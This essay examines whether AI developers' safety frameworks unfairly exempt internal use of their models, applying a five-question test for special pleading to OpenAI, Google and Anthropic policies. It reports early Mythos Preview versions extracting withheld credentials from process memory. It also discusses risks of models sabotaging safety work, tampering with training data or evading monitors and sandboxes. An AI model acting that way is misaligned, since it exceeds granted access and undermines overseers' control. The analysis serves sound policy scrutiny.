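# Is It Special Pleading to Exempt a Developer's Own Use of Its AI Models from Frontier Safety Thresholds?

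## What is internal deployment, and what do safety thresholds do?

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, for real work and not only for testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". External deployment, or release, begins when anyone outside the company can use the model, whether a few partner firms or the whole public. The most advanced models go through internal deployment first, which usually lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

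Some models may never go beyond internal deployment. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public. According to more than two dozen sources, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

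The rules meant to keep such models safe come largely from the companies themselves. A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, and what it must do when a model has one. The research group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one. By December 2025, when METR published its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

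### How a capability threshold works

Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability. Once a model reaches one, the company has to put certain safeguards in place.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares ability with other things a company could base its thresholds on. One is the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, since better methods can produce a risky model with less computing. Another is the risk itself, which aviation regulators cap by setting an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Nobody has the accident data to estimate such a number well for AI. Ability is a compromise because testers can measure it and it is more closely tied to harm than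 computing power is. The Forum concedes that an ability threshold may miss how people go on to use a system, which also affects how much harm it does. It wants companies to set thresholds in advance, partly because some safeguards take a long time to build and partly because safety decisions otherwise become ad hoc.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, shows the whole procedure. The company first names a harm, in this case a catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons, and then sets levels of ability. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon of this kind and use it. The higher level, CB-2, concerns helping more capable people, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, with novel weapons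 that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and safety results, describes several kinds of tests. Experts tried to get dangerous help from the model (red-teaming). Biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios with its assistance. Automated tests measured its knowledge and its skill at long tasks. For much of this work, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model could do when it refuses to answer. No participant in the scenario trial produced a plan without critical flaws, and neither did the model when it worked with its own software tools.

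The last step is to match safeguards to the result. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of the CB-2 threshold. It found it hard to be confident about CB-1 and applied the safeguards anyway. These included classifiers (separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests as they arrive and block the answers) and controls on who could be exempted from them.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a good deal of judgment. Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company relied on trends in past performance and on its staff's assessments of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledged that both are weaker evidence.

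### One model, from training to release

Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. With previous models, staff could start using a snapshot (a saved version from some point in training) as soon as tests run during training looked acceptable. This time the company added a 24-hour testing period, during which it let only a small group use the model and kept it out of internal tools where it could act on its own. Specialists in alignment, security and the study of models' inner workings ran about a dozen quick checks, such as replaying a week of real internal coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make it up. They found no evidence that the model had coherent goals at odds with what its developers intended, and recommended going ahead.

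Wider internal use began on February 24, 2026. Anthropic later wrote that the 24-hour check had missed the most concerning behavior, which the company found only while monitoring the model as staff used it.

Before the public heard of the model, Anthropic shared early versions with a few pilot users and gave the model to external testers, including government organizations. On April 7, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. Anthropic published the system card, with its findings on CB-1 and CB-2, also on April 7. That was exactly six weeks after February 24, which is consistent with the "at least six weeks" of internal availability that Maheshwari and colleagues report.

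Anthropic never released Mythos Preview beyond limited access. On June 9, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, it launched Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the company's first Mythos-class model for general use. The Mythos line has stayed restricted since then, and Anthropic offers a recent version only to vetted organizations, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

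Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from its framework's requirements, so this sequence is not an example of a capability threshold working as intended. The company withheld it as a precaution, mainly because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The phrase "before deployment" is loose, as these dates show. Suppose a rule requires a certain safeguard to be ready before deployment. For Mythos Preview, the deadline could be February 24, when wide internal use began, the day the first pilot user outside the company got access, or April 7, when the partner program opened. If "deployment" means general release, the deadline never arrived, because Anthropic never released this model to everyone. A company that finished the safeguard on April 6 would be a day early if deployment began with the partner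 program, but almost six weeks late if it began with wide internal use.

The deadline could also be set earlier than the start of internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the more severe of the two levels in the company's framework. Astra was still unreleased, so a rule that took effect only at release would not yet have applied to it.

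### What companies use unreleased models for

Much of the work that developers give their internal models is building more AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) groups the most sensitive uses as "privileged tasks": AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the company's infrastructure for developing and running models. Developers may use an internal model for all of these tasks, none of which involve a customer's chatbot.

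Mythos Preview had a part in most of these. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risk that the model might act against its developers' intentions, describes wide use across research and development, model training, security, and the safeguards on the company's products. People checked in often in some of these settings but not in others. The model frequently worked as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, running commands and using the company's computing resources. Anthropic withheld permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who can reach which systems. But the company judged that the model still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions it was worried about, and that limits on permissions alone could not rule out any of them.

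Companies also use models to monitor other models. To review how Mythos Preview behaved during training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model, summarize them and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. Opus 4.6 was already on the market, but companies also give unreleased models the privileged task of evaluating other models. A model that does this work affects what its developers learn about the next one.

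Stix and colleagues point out that an internal model may also have different safeguards, tools and permissions from the version that customers eventually get. The results of a safety test on the released product therefore do not necessarily apply to the version that staff used months earlier.

### Three ways a model can lead to harm

A dangerous ability causes harm only through some route, called a risk pathway. Three risk pathways matter for comparing internal and external use.

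The most familiar risk is misuse, in which a person asks the model for help with a cyberattack or a weapon and the model gives it. Misuse safeguards include training the model to refuse, classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, and checks on who holds an account. Fable 5's safeguards are particularly strict. When a user's request touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic has a less capable model answer instead. Many of these safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so a company can vary them from one user to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same weights in two configurations. Fable 5 has the full safeguards and is for the public, while Mythos 5 has some of them lifted for vetted partners.

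In a theft, an outside hacker or a member of staff copies the weights and runs the model on other machines, where the developer's classifiers and account checks no longer apply. Developers use security controls to prevent this, and eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include measures to protect the weights. The risk exists as soon as the weights are worth stealing, even if the model hasn't been released.

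In the third pathway, the model takes a damaging action that nobody asked for or authorized. Anthropic's examples include a model that quietly does poor work on safety research, hides weaknesses in the company's code, or tampers with its successors' training data. The harm occurs only if the model attempts the action and succeeds. Misalignment safeguards include training and alignment tests, which are meant to make an attempt unlikely, and monitoring, blocking and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), which are meant to make an attempt fail.

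Milder versions of this have already occurred. Anthropic reports that in several cases, early versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials the company had deliberately withheld. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden aim. A classifier that detects questions about weapons would not have helped, since nobody had asked a dangerous question.

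| Risk pathway | Who acts | Class of safeguard | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person with access to the model | Misuse safeguards | Refusals, classifiers, account checks |
| Theft | An outsider or staff member who copies the weights | Security controls | Protected storage, limits on who can reach the weights |
| The model's own unauthorized actions | The model | Misalignment safeguards | Alignment tests, monitoring, sandboxes, blocking |

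The pathways overlap somewhat. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, that would be both an unauthorized action and a theft, and good security would help against both. Still, a safeguard against one pathway can be nearly useless against another, and companies already match safeguards to stages with this in mind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns sandboxes to the research stage, alignment testing and close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment "at scale" to external deployment.

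Critics can call an arrangement like this special pleading, which means claiming an exception to a general rule without a relevant reason. Companies say they base their safeguards on what a model can do, yet the safeguards they require for the same model can depend on whether the user is a customer or the company itself.

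## When is an exception to a rule special pleading?

Most rules have exceptions, and a person may have good reason to claim one. Special pleading is the mistake of claiming an exception without a good reason. The name comes from British common law, where special pleading was a procedure for establishing exactly what two parties disagreed about. They answered each other's pleas in turn, under strict rules, until one of them could not continue. The rules grew so complicated that people had to hire specialists, and a plea could fail on a technicality. *The Fallacy of Special Pleading* (2017), an essay that doubts whether the concept is very useful, suggests that the fallacy got its name from the procedure's reputation for such complications, though the history is hard to trace.

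Some writers use "special pleading" to mean arguing only one side of a question, as Suber notes in *The One-Sidedness Fallacy*. Most use it to mean a faulty claim to an exception, but they differ on what makes the claim faulty.

Bradley Dowden's *Fallacies*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, classes special pleading as a form of inconsistency. It occurs when someone applies a general principle in various situations but not in one that interests them, even though the principle properly applies there too. Dowden's example is a person who says that everyone has a duty to help the police, and therefore supports investigations of corrupt officers. When the police ask about robberies in the person's own building, the person claims to know nothing, to avoid informing on the neighbors.

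Damer (2009), in *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*, puts the fault in missing support. Special pleaders apply a rule to other people and refuse to apply it to themselves, or to a situation in which they have a personal interest, "without providing sufficient evidence to support such an exception." Fallacy Files' *Special Pleading*, a page on a reference site, concentrates on people who do give a reason, but an irrelevant one. It sets out their argument roughly like this:

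- Things of kind X generally get treatment Y.
- This thing is of kind X.
- But it has characteristic I, which makes it an exception.
- So it should not get treatment Y.

The argument is fallacious when I is irrelevant, but it can be good when I is relevant, because the rule only describes what "generally" happens. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) quotes Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, describing this kind of tentative reasoning as "subject to defeat by the special circumstances" of a particular case.

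Under Dowden's definition, a critic has to show that the principle applies to the exempted case, whereas under Damer's it is enough that the person claiming the exception has not supported it. Damer holds that anyone who treats apparently similar cases differently must justify doing so. Dowden adds that whoever alleges a fallacy also bears the burden of proving it.

### Why like cases call for like treatment

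All three definitions rest on the principle of fairness that like cases should be treated alike unless they differ in a relevant way. Suppose a library bans food because crumbs attract insects that eat the books. Crumbs from a librarian's sandwich attract as many insects as crumbs from a reader's, so a librarian who accepts this reason for stopping readers from eating has also accepted a reason to stop eating at her own desk.

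She could decide that the insects don't matter and drop the rule for everyone. She could also show that her own lunch is less likely to attract insects, perhaps because she eats in a closed staff room, away from the books, and cleaners sweep it every evening. But she can't consistently treat crumbs as a good enough reason to restrict readers and no reason to restrict herself.

A relevant difference, then, is one that bears on the reason for the rule. The librarian may differ from the readers in many other ways. She has worked there for twenty years, has a key to the building, and knows the collection better than anyone, but none of this makes the insects less likely to come.

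### Five questions to ask about an exception

The definitions and the fairness principle together yield a test that anyone can apply to a claimed exception:

1. What is the reason for the rule?
2. Does the case fall under that reason?
3. What difference does the person cite to justify the exception?
4. Does that difference bear on the reason for the rule?
5. Would the person accept the same exception for anyone else with that difference?

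If the reason for a rule doesn't apply to a case, no exception is needed. Otherwise, claiming an exception is special pleading unless the person claiming it cites a difference that bears on that reason and is willing to let others benefit from the same difference.

Fallacy Files gives an example of an unjustified exception from Suffolk County, New York. In 2004 the president of a police union there told a newspaper that the union discouraged officers from ticketing one another, and that they should extend the same "professional courtesy" to one another's families. Speed limits exist because fast driving kills people, and that reason applies to off-duty officers in private cars and to their families. The union based the exemption on being a police officer or related to one, which doesn't make speeding any safer. The union also probably wouldn't agree that nurses and their families should be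 spared tickets as a professional courtesy.

The union could have made the better argument that police officers have special training in driving fast, since training does affect how dangerous fast driving is. But that argument would not exempt the officers' families, and it would exempt professional racing drivers. If the union then refused to exempt racing drivers, it would again be special pleading, because it would be applying a relevant difference only to its own members.

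Letting a police officer speed to an emergency call is not special pleading. The car is still dangerous, so the reason for the speed limit still applies. But someone may die if the officer arrives late, and a rule meant to protect lives has to take that life into account. Ambulance crews and firefighters can claim the same exception, and few police officers would object. The exception also has conditions. Lights and a siren warn other drivers, which offsets some of the added danger, and an officer driving to lunch has to keep to the limit.

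A relevant difference supports an exception only to the extent that it addresses the reasons for the rule. This matters most when there is more than one reason. For example, a restaurant might ban animals because they make noise and because some customers are allergic. A dog's being very quiet addresses the noise but not the allergies, so it is relevant but not enough to justify an exception.

The question about other people also helps identify bad claims in which the reason is relevant but doesn't distinguish the person claiming the exception from the others. Damer describes a husband who says he is too tired after work to cook, clean or look after the children, so his wife should do it all. She also has a full-time job and is tired. Tiredness is a sensible reason for wanting someone else to do the chores, but it doesn't justify leaving them to his wife, because she has the same reason not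 to do them.

### Errors that resemble special pleading

It is a fallacy of accident to argue that surgeons are criminals because cutting people with a knife is a crime. The fallacy is applying a rule to a case where a real exception exists. The law against cutting people protects them from injuries they have not agreed to. A surgeon's patients have agreed to be cut, and the operation is meant to help them. Both differences bear on the reason for the law, and the exemption applies to any qualified surgeon with a consenting patient, so it passes the test.

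In a more everyday example from Damer, a resort manager turns away a blind woman's guide dog because letting it in would mean "a whole menagerie." The manager's worry about precedent is misplaced, because an exception for guide dogs would admit other guide dogs but no other animals. Fallacy Files mentions that some people with no disability try to use the exception too, which is a reason to check who qualifies for it.

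Special pleading is exempting a case from a rule because of a difference that doesn't bear on the reason for the rule, and the fallacy of accident is the opposite error of ignoring a difference that does. Someone who accuses another of special pleading can easily commit the fallacy of accident. A critic of AI companies might argue that safeguards should depend on what a model can do, that the model can do the same things inside the company as outside it, and that the safeguards must therefore be the same. This argument assumes that nothing about internal use could be relevant, which is the point in dispute.

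Instead of asking for an exception, a person can redefine a word so that the rule no longer covers the case. Dowden gives the classic example, "No True Scotsman." Smith says that all Scotsmen are loyal and brave. Jones names one who ran from the enemy, and Smith replies that this man can't have been a true Scotsman. Damer describes a related move, the distinction without a difference, with the example of a student who denies copying from a classmate's paper and admits only to looking at it to jog their memory.

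We can answer such moves by asking whether the reason for the rule applies to the case, whatever the case is called. If the librarian calls her crackers a snack and says the ban covers only meals, they still leave the same crumbs. Similarly, a company could exempt its own use of a model from a safety rule that takes effect "before deployment" by reading "deployment" as "release."

Still, some rules have a narrow scope for good reasons. A law that requires lifeguards at swimming pools does not unfairly exempt bathtubs. *The Fallacy of Special Pleading* raises the possibility that an apparent exception may fall outside the area the rule was meant to cover. But anyone who draws that boundary needs the same kind of justification as someone who claims an exception, so something about bathtubs must make lifeguards less necessary.

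Finally, an exception can rest on a belief that is relevant but false. This is not special pleading, because, as *The Fallacy of Special Pleading* puts it, "it's not a fallacy to be wrong." Suppose a hospital requires masks around frail patients because staff can spread an infection before they notice symptoms. A nurse goes without one because she believes that her vaccination stops her from passing the infection on, and she would exempt every vaccinated colleague for the same reason. If she were right, her vaccination would be relevant to the reason for the rule. If the vaccine protects only the person who receives it, her exemption is unjustified and endangers her patients, but her mistake is about how the vaccine works.

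A claim can cite the right kind of difference and still be special pleading if the person accepts weaker evidence for their own exception than for other people's. Suppose the nurse would want to see a clinical trial before she let a colleague go without a mask, but relies on something she half remembers from a newspaper in her own case. She is exempting herself from a rule about how much proof people need. It therefore helps to ask how well the person has checked the belief, and whether they would accept equally weak evidence from somebody else.

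### Objections to the charge

*The Fallacy of Special Pleading* argues that the label "special pleading" adds nothing. If people break a rule they accept without giving a reason, they have contradicted themselves. If their reason is irrelevant, they have committed the fallacy of irrelevance. If it is relevant but mistaken, they are simply wrong. If they never accepted the rule as general, disputing it is not an error of reasoning. The essay suggests that people like the phrase mainly because it lets them hint at bad motives while seeming to make a neutral point of logic.

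Much of this is right, and it is a good reason to rely on the five questions more than on the label. Dowden quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher Thomas Schwartz, who says that textbooks of fallacies tend to stop before the hard work of showing that the conditions for a fallacy hold. But a special case of irrelevance can deserve its own name if it is common and people have trouble seeing it in themselves. The worry about rules that a person never accepted also applies less to AI companies, because they wrote their own frameworks, though they can still dispute how widely they meant a rule to apply.

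A company that benefits from an exception may still have a sound argument for it. Pointing to the benefit does not refute the argument, but it does justify a closer look. Dowden imagines a plan for a shopping center that came from the owner of the neighboring estate, who is likely to profit from it. It would be a fallacy to reject the plan for that reason alone, but not to ask a planning commission for independent verification.

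Another objection is that a policy is not an argument. A framework's requirements for certain safeguards before release, and fewer before internal use, are instructions with no premises or conclusion, and instructions can be unwise or unfair without being fallacious. This is correct, so the charge can apply only to the justification that a company or its defenders give for the policy. If they give none, the exception lacks support, which is a serious criticism under Damer's rule that different treatment needs justifying, but there is no reasoning to call fallacious. The framework may itself contain such reasoning, if it explains why dangerous abilities call for safeguards and then exempts a case that the explanation plainly covers.

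An exception can also be right even if the justification given for it is bad. Suppose a man insists on bringing his dog into a restaurant because he is a regular customer. This is special pleading, since his loyalty has nothing to do with the reasons to keep dogs out, such as noise or allergies. But if he is blind and the dog guides him, the restaurant should let them both in, even though he gave a bad reason. Concluding that a claim is false because someone argued badly for it is a fallacy called the argument from fallacy.

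A charge of special pleading can defeat one justification for an exception while another still supports it. People defend lighter safeguards on internal use by pointing to the small number of vetted users, containment within the company, differences in the risks, and the needs of research, cost and secrecy. Each of these is a separate argument, and a fair critic has to answer it in its strongest form, even if a company has put it carelessly. Companies, in turn, have to justify each lighter safeguard separately, because an argument that justifies dropping a filter on dangerous questions may do nothing to justify weaker protection against theft.

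## Do the companies' frameworks exempt their own use?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all written rules that cover models used only by their own staff, so none of them exempts internal use entirely. For example, all four have required security controls against theft whether or not a model is on sale. But when a model passes a threshold for helping with weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI and Google require misuse safeguards before customers can use it, but not before employees can. OpenAI's exemption applies only below its Critical threshold.

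The details depend on the frameworks' wording, which the companies revise often. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026, and Meta published version 2 of its own ten days earlier. Anthropic issued four versions between February and May 2026. OpenAI's main text, a second version dated April 15, 2025, is the oldest. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. At the end of September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wants before training runs. The 2025 version remains the relevant one until a replacement appears.

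### What OpenAI requires at High

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. The safeguards at High differ by category.

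OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the help against the tools available in 2021. A High model needs strong security controls, as well as misuse safeguards "before external deployment." OpenAI lists no additional requirement for when employees start using the model.

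A model has High cyber ability if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically. Here OpenAI again requires security controls, along with misuse safeguards for external deployment, but it also requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment." It applies this rule to internal use because a model that can hack and work for a long time without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitors that constrain it inside the company. OpenAI would then have trouble tracking any of the other risks.

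OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it helps the company's research as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The only safeguards listed for such a model are security controls. Selling the model to customers adds no requirement in this category, so this is not an exception for internal use. The lack of other safeguards is still surprising, because a model that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside an AI company. OpenAI treats High as a milestone by which it expects to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. This is an investment plan, and staff can use the model even if the investments are behind schedule.

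OpenAI requires security controls earliest, while it is still developing a High model. These include limiting each employee's access to what the job needs, logging that access, having staff on call around the clock, and bringing in outside auditors. OpenAI designs the controls against "external and internal adversaries," so they cover theft by employees as well as attacks by hackers.

### What changes at Critical

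At the Critical threshold, OpenAI no longer distinguishes between internal and external use and requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans." For all three categories, it also commits to halting development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The thresholds are high. In biology, a model would have to help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or carry out the full engineering of a threat with lab equipment and no human help. In cybersecurity, it would have to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself. For self-improvement, OpenAI's early sign is an AI research scientist better than any human. Its late sign is a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

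OpenAI adds that its approach to Critical models must withstand malicious people "either internal or external," so the company accepts that an employee could misuse a model. Its biological and cyber rules for High models don't include that possibility.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model had reached Critical by September 1, 2026, and OpenAI had yet to update the framework.

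### Which internal models count

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold, unless the company has already documented how it handles the risks. The framework's examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" that substantially advances what AI can do. The framework can therefore cover an agent that OpenAI builds for its own engineers and never sells.

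It is less clear whether OpenAI's framework covers some internal models, such as an agent only slightly better than the last one or a model that answers researchers' questions without acting as an agent. Such a model can still be covered if it has a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, because the framework's list of covered models only gives examples. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, decides unclear cases. If OpenAI forecasts a severe risk before release, it can also test a version from partway through training.

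If a model is covered, OpenAI tests it and sends the results to the panel, but coverage does not determine which safeguards are required. OpenAI could test an internal agent, find that it has High biological ability, and still not have to apply misuse safeguards, because those are not required until external deployment.

### One model, three dates

Suppose OpenAI finishes training an agent on March 1, and the agent is High in all three categories. On March 2, twenty researchers start trying it out. On March 16, the whole company gets access. On May 4, it goes on sale.

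The security controls must be working on March 1, since they apply during development. Nothing more is required on March 2 unless use by twenty researchers counts as a large-scale deployment. OpenAI doesn't say how many people make a deployment large-scale.

By March 16, OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards, because of the agent's cyber ability. It can meet this requirement by establishing one or more of five claims, as long as they deal with every plausible known route to severe harm:

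- The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- It has good values and applies them in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule the harm out.
- Human and AI overseers would catch the harm and stop it.
- The system gives the model no means of doing the harm.

The first claim would be hard to defend for an agent this capable. OpenAI might instead rely on the fourth, using a second AI to monitor the agent's actions, a person to approve the risky ones, and a log that nobody can edit. Testers could check this by training an agent to misbehave and measuring how often the monitor detects it.

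By May 4, OpenAI needs misuse safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity. Besides the usual refusals, filters and account checks, these might include training the agent to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Self-improvement adds no requirements beyond the security controls on any of the three dates.

For the seven weeks from March 16 to May 4, an employee could ask the agent for help with a pathogen, and no rule for High models clearly requires a filter to block the answer. OpenAI might well have a filter, and the agent might refuse anyway. But if there were no filter and the agent answered, the company would not have broken its framework.

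If the agent in the example were no better at hacking than its predecessors and fell short of High in cybersecurity, the March 16 deadline would not apply. The whole company could start using an agent that does the work of a research engineer and can help a novice make a biological weapon, with only the security controls clearly required. If OpenAI instead kept the original agent for itself, neither the May 4 date nor the deadline for misuse safeguards would apply, no matter how many employees used the agent or for how long.

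The rules can also be read as requiring safeguards before internal use. OpenAI states, as a general principle, that High models must have adequate safeguards "before they are deployed," and it refers to agents "deployed only internally," which suggests that internal use is a form of deployment. On that reading, OpenAI would need to address the biological risk by March 16.

But the narrower reading seems more natural, because the specific rules for biology and cybersecurity both specify external deployment, and a specific rule usually overrides a general one.

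The broader reading would change less than it seems to, because OpenAI could argue that its staff will not use the model to cause severe harm. It accepts this kind of argument, called "trust-based access", as a way to meet the misuse standard. The main difference is that someone would have to write the argument down and the Safety Advisory Group would have to assess it. OpenAI can make the same argument about trusted customers, so this leniency is not limited to its own use.

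### Why only hacking triggers misalignment safeguards

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, noticed the same dependence on cyber ability. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman welcomes the new framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment, which the previous version barely addressed. But only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that any safeguard works. The post's subtitle on Stein-Perlman's site, AI Lab Watch, calls the framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate."

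This is accurate for the three tracked categories, but OpenAI also lists abilities it is still researching. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction. To address it, OpenAI proposes requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category, including biology and self-improvement. But OpenAI calls this a "potential response," sets no date for it, and defers deciding what must be ready before internal and external deployment. So cybersecurity is still the only category in which reaching High triggers a misalignment requirement tied to internal use.

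Singling out hacking makes some sense, because a model that knows a great deal about pathogens but can't break into anything would struggle to escape a well-built sandbox. The argument is much weaker for self-improvement. A model that helps with AI research could do poor work on a safety project or tamper with training data without any hacking skill if researchers had already given it access to both.

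OpenAI's practice now goes further than its written framework. In August 2026, OpenAI said it now requires automated monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. This requirement applies before deployment of any kind, whether or not the model is rated High in cybersecurity. It is an improvement, but a company can drop a practice more quietly than a published commitment.

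OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It applies to models the company has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. This again covers internal use for one risk pathway and leaves out misuse by staff. The wording is also inconsistent. One passage refers to deploying models internally, but another says that a model with acceptable risks may be approved for "internal use" and "may be deployed," as if those were different things.

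### Google exempts internal misuse by name

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, defines its terms much more clearly. It distinguishes internal from external deployment in the usual way, by whether anyone outside the company has the model. It also defines "high-risk internal deployments," in which employees use a model for something that could lead to severe harm, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating machine learning research.

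Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, and it has added lower ones for less severe harm. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, for example in cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google's framework requires it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level with measures such as refusals, monitoring and user verification. This reduction is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development." None of the other three companies states an exemption so plainly.

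Google judges that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls already deal with the risk of misuse by insiders, so further measures are unnecessary "at this stage." This is at least the right kind of reason, because it concerns how likely misuse is, and the rule exists to prevent misuse.

Security measures also apply to internal models. For its critical misuse thresholds, Google recommends security that accounts for insiders and well-resourced criminals, with measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams and sandboxes for untrusted data. But it can accept weaker security if that matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

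The rules for machine learning research are stricter about internal use. A model reaches the first of two critical thresholds when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. In both cases, Google must reduce the risk before external or high-risk internal deployment, and a governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

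Google explains in a footnote that these rules differ from the misuse rules because the two categories differ in "which deployment could lead to severe harm." This is an argument from a relevant difference. Google expects research automation to be dangerous inside the company, so it regulates internal use.

However, a model reaches the first research threshold only once it "has been used to accelerate AI development," so staff must have put it to high-risk use before the threshold can require safeguards for that use. Google partly addresses this in two ways. It sets earlier alert levels to warn that a critical threshold may be near. It also has a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control." From then on, Google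 periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal use, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if the risk is too great.

Google promises a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but not before internal use. For internal use, it says only that it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development. Employees could therefore use a model for some time before Google finds that the model has crossed a threshold.

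Google allows a similar exception for a small number of trusted outside testers. It may give them a model without first doing the full assessment, provided that the governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google thus extends the exception to outsiders who, like its employees, are few and trusted, whereas a company guilty of special pleading would be expected to keep it to itself. However, Google does not require the same risk decision for ordinary internal use.

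### Anthropic counted employees as users

Until February 2026, Anthropic's rules took the opposite approach to Google's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had "Deployment Standards" for safe use by customers and by "internal users (i.e., our employees)." The policy set a threshold much like CB-1 but also included radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that reached it had to meet a stricter standard, ASL-3, for both deployment and security. On its face, this requirement covered use by staff as well as customers.

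A framework can cover employees without giving them the same filters as customers. In plans from 2024, Anthropic (2026) described access controls that would fit safeguards to the setting and the expected users. A partner that needed looser safeguards could have them after Anthropic had checked its trustworthiness and purpose. Under this approach, the rule covers everyone and some users qualify for an adjustment, whereas Google's misuse rule excludes employees from the start. Both approaches may lead to the same filter settings, but Anthropic's requires the company to explain the adjustment.

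In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general. The standard had never covered highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change reduced the protection against theft by staff, but it applied equally to released and unreleased models, so it did not favor internal use.

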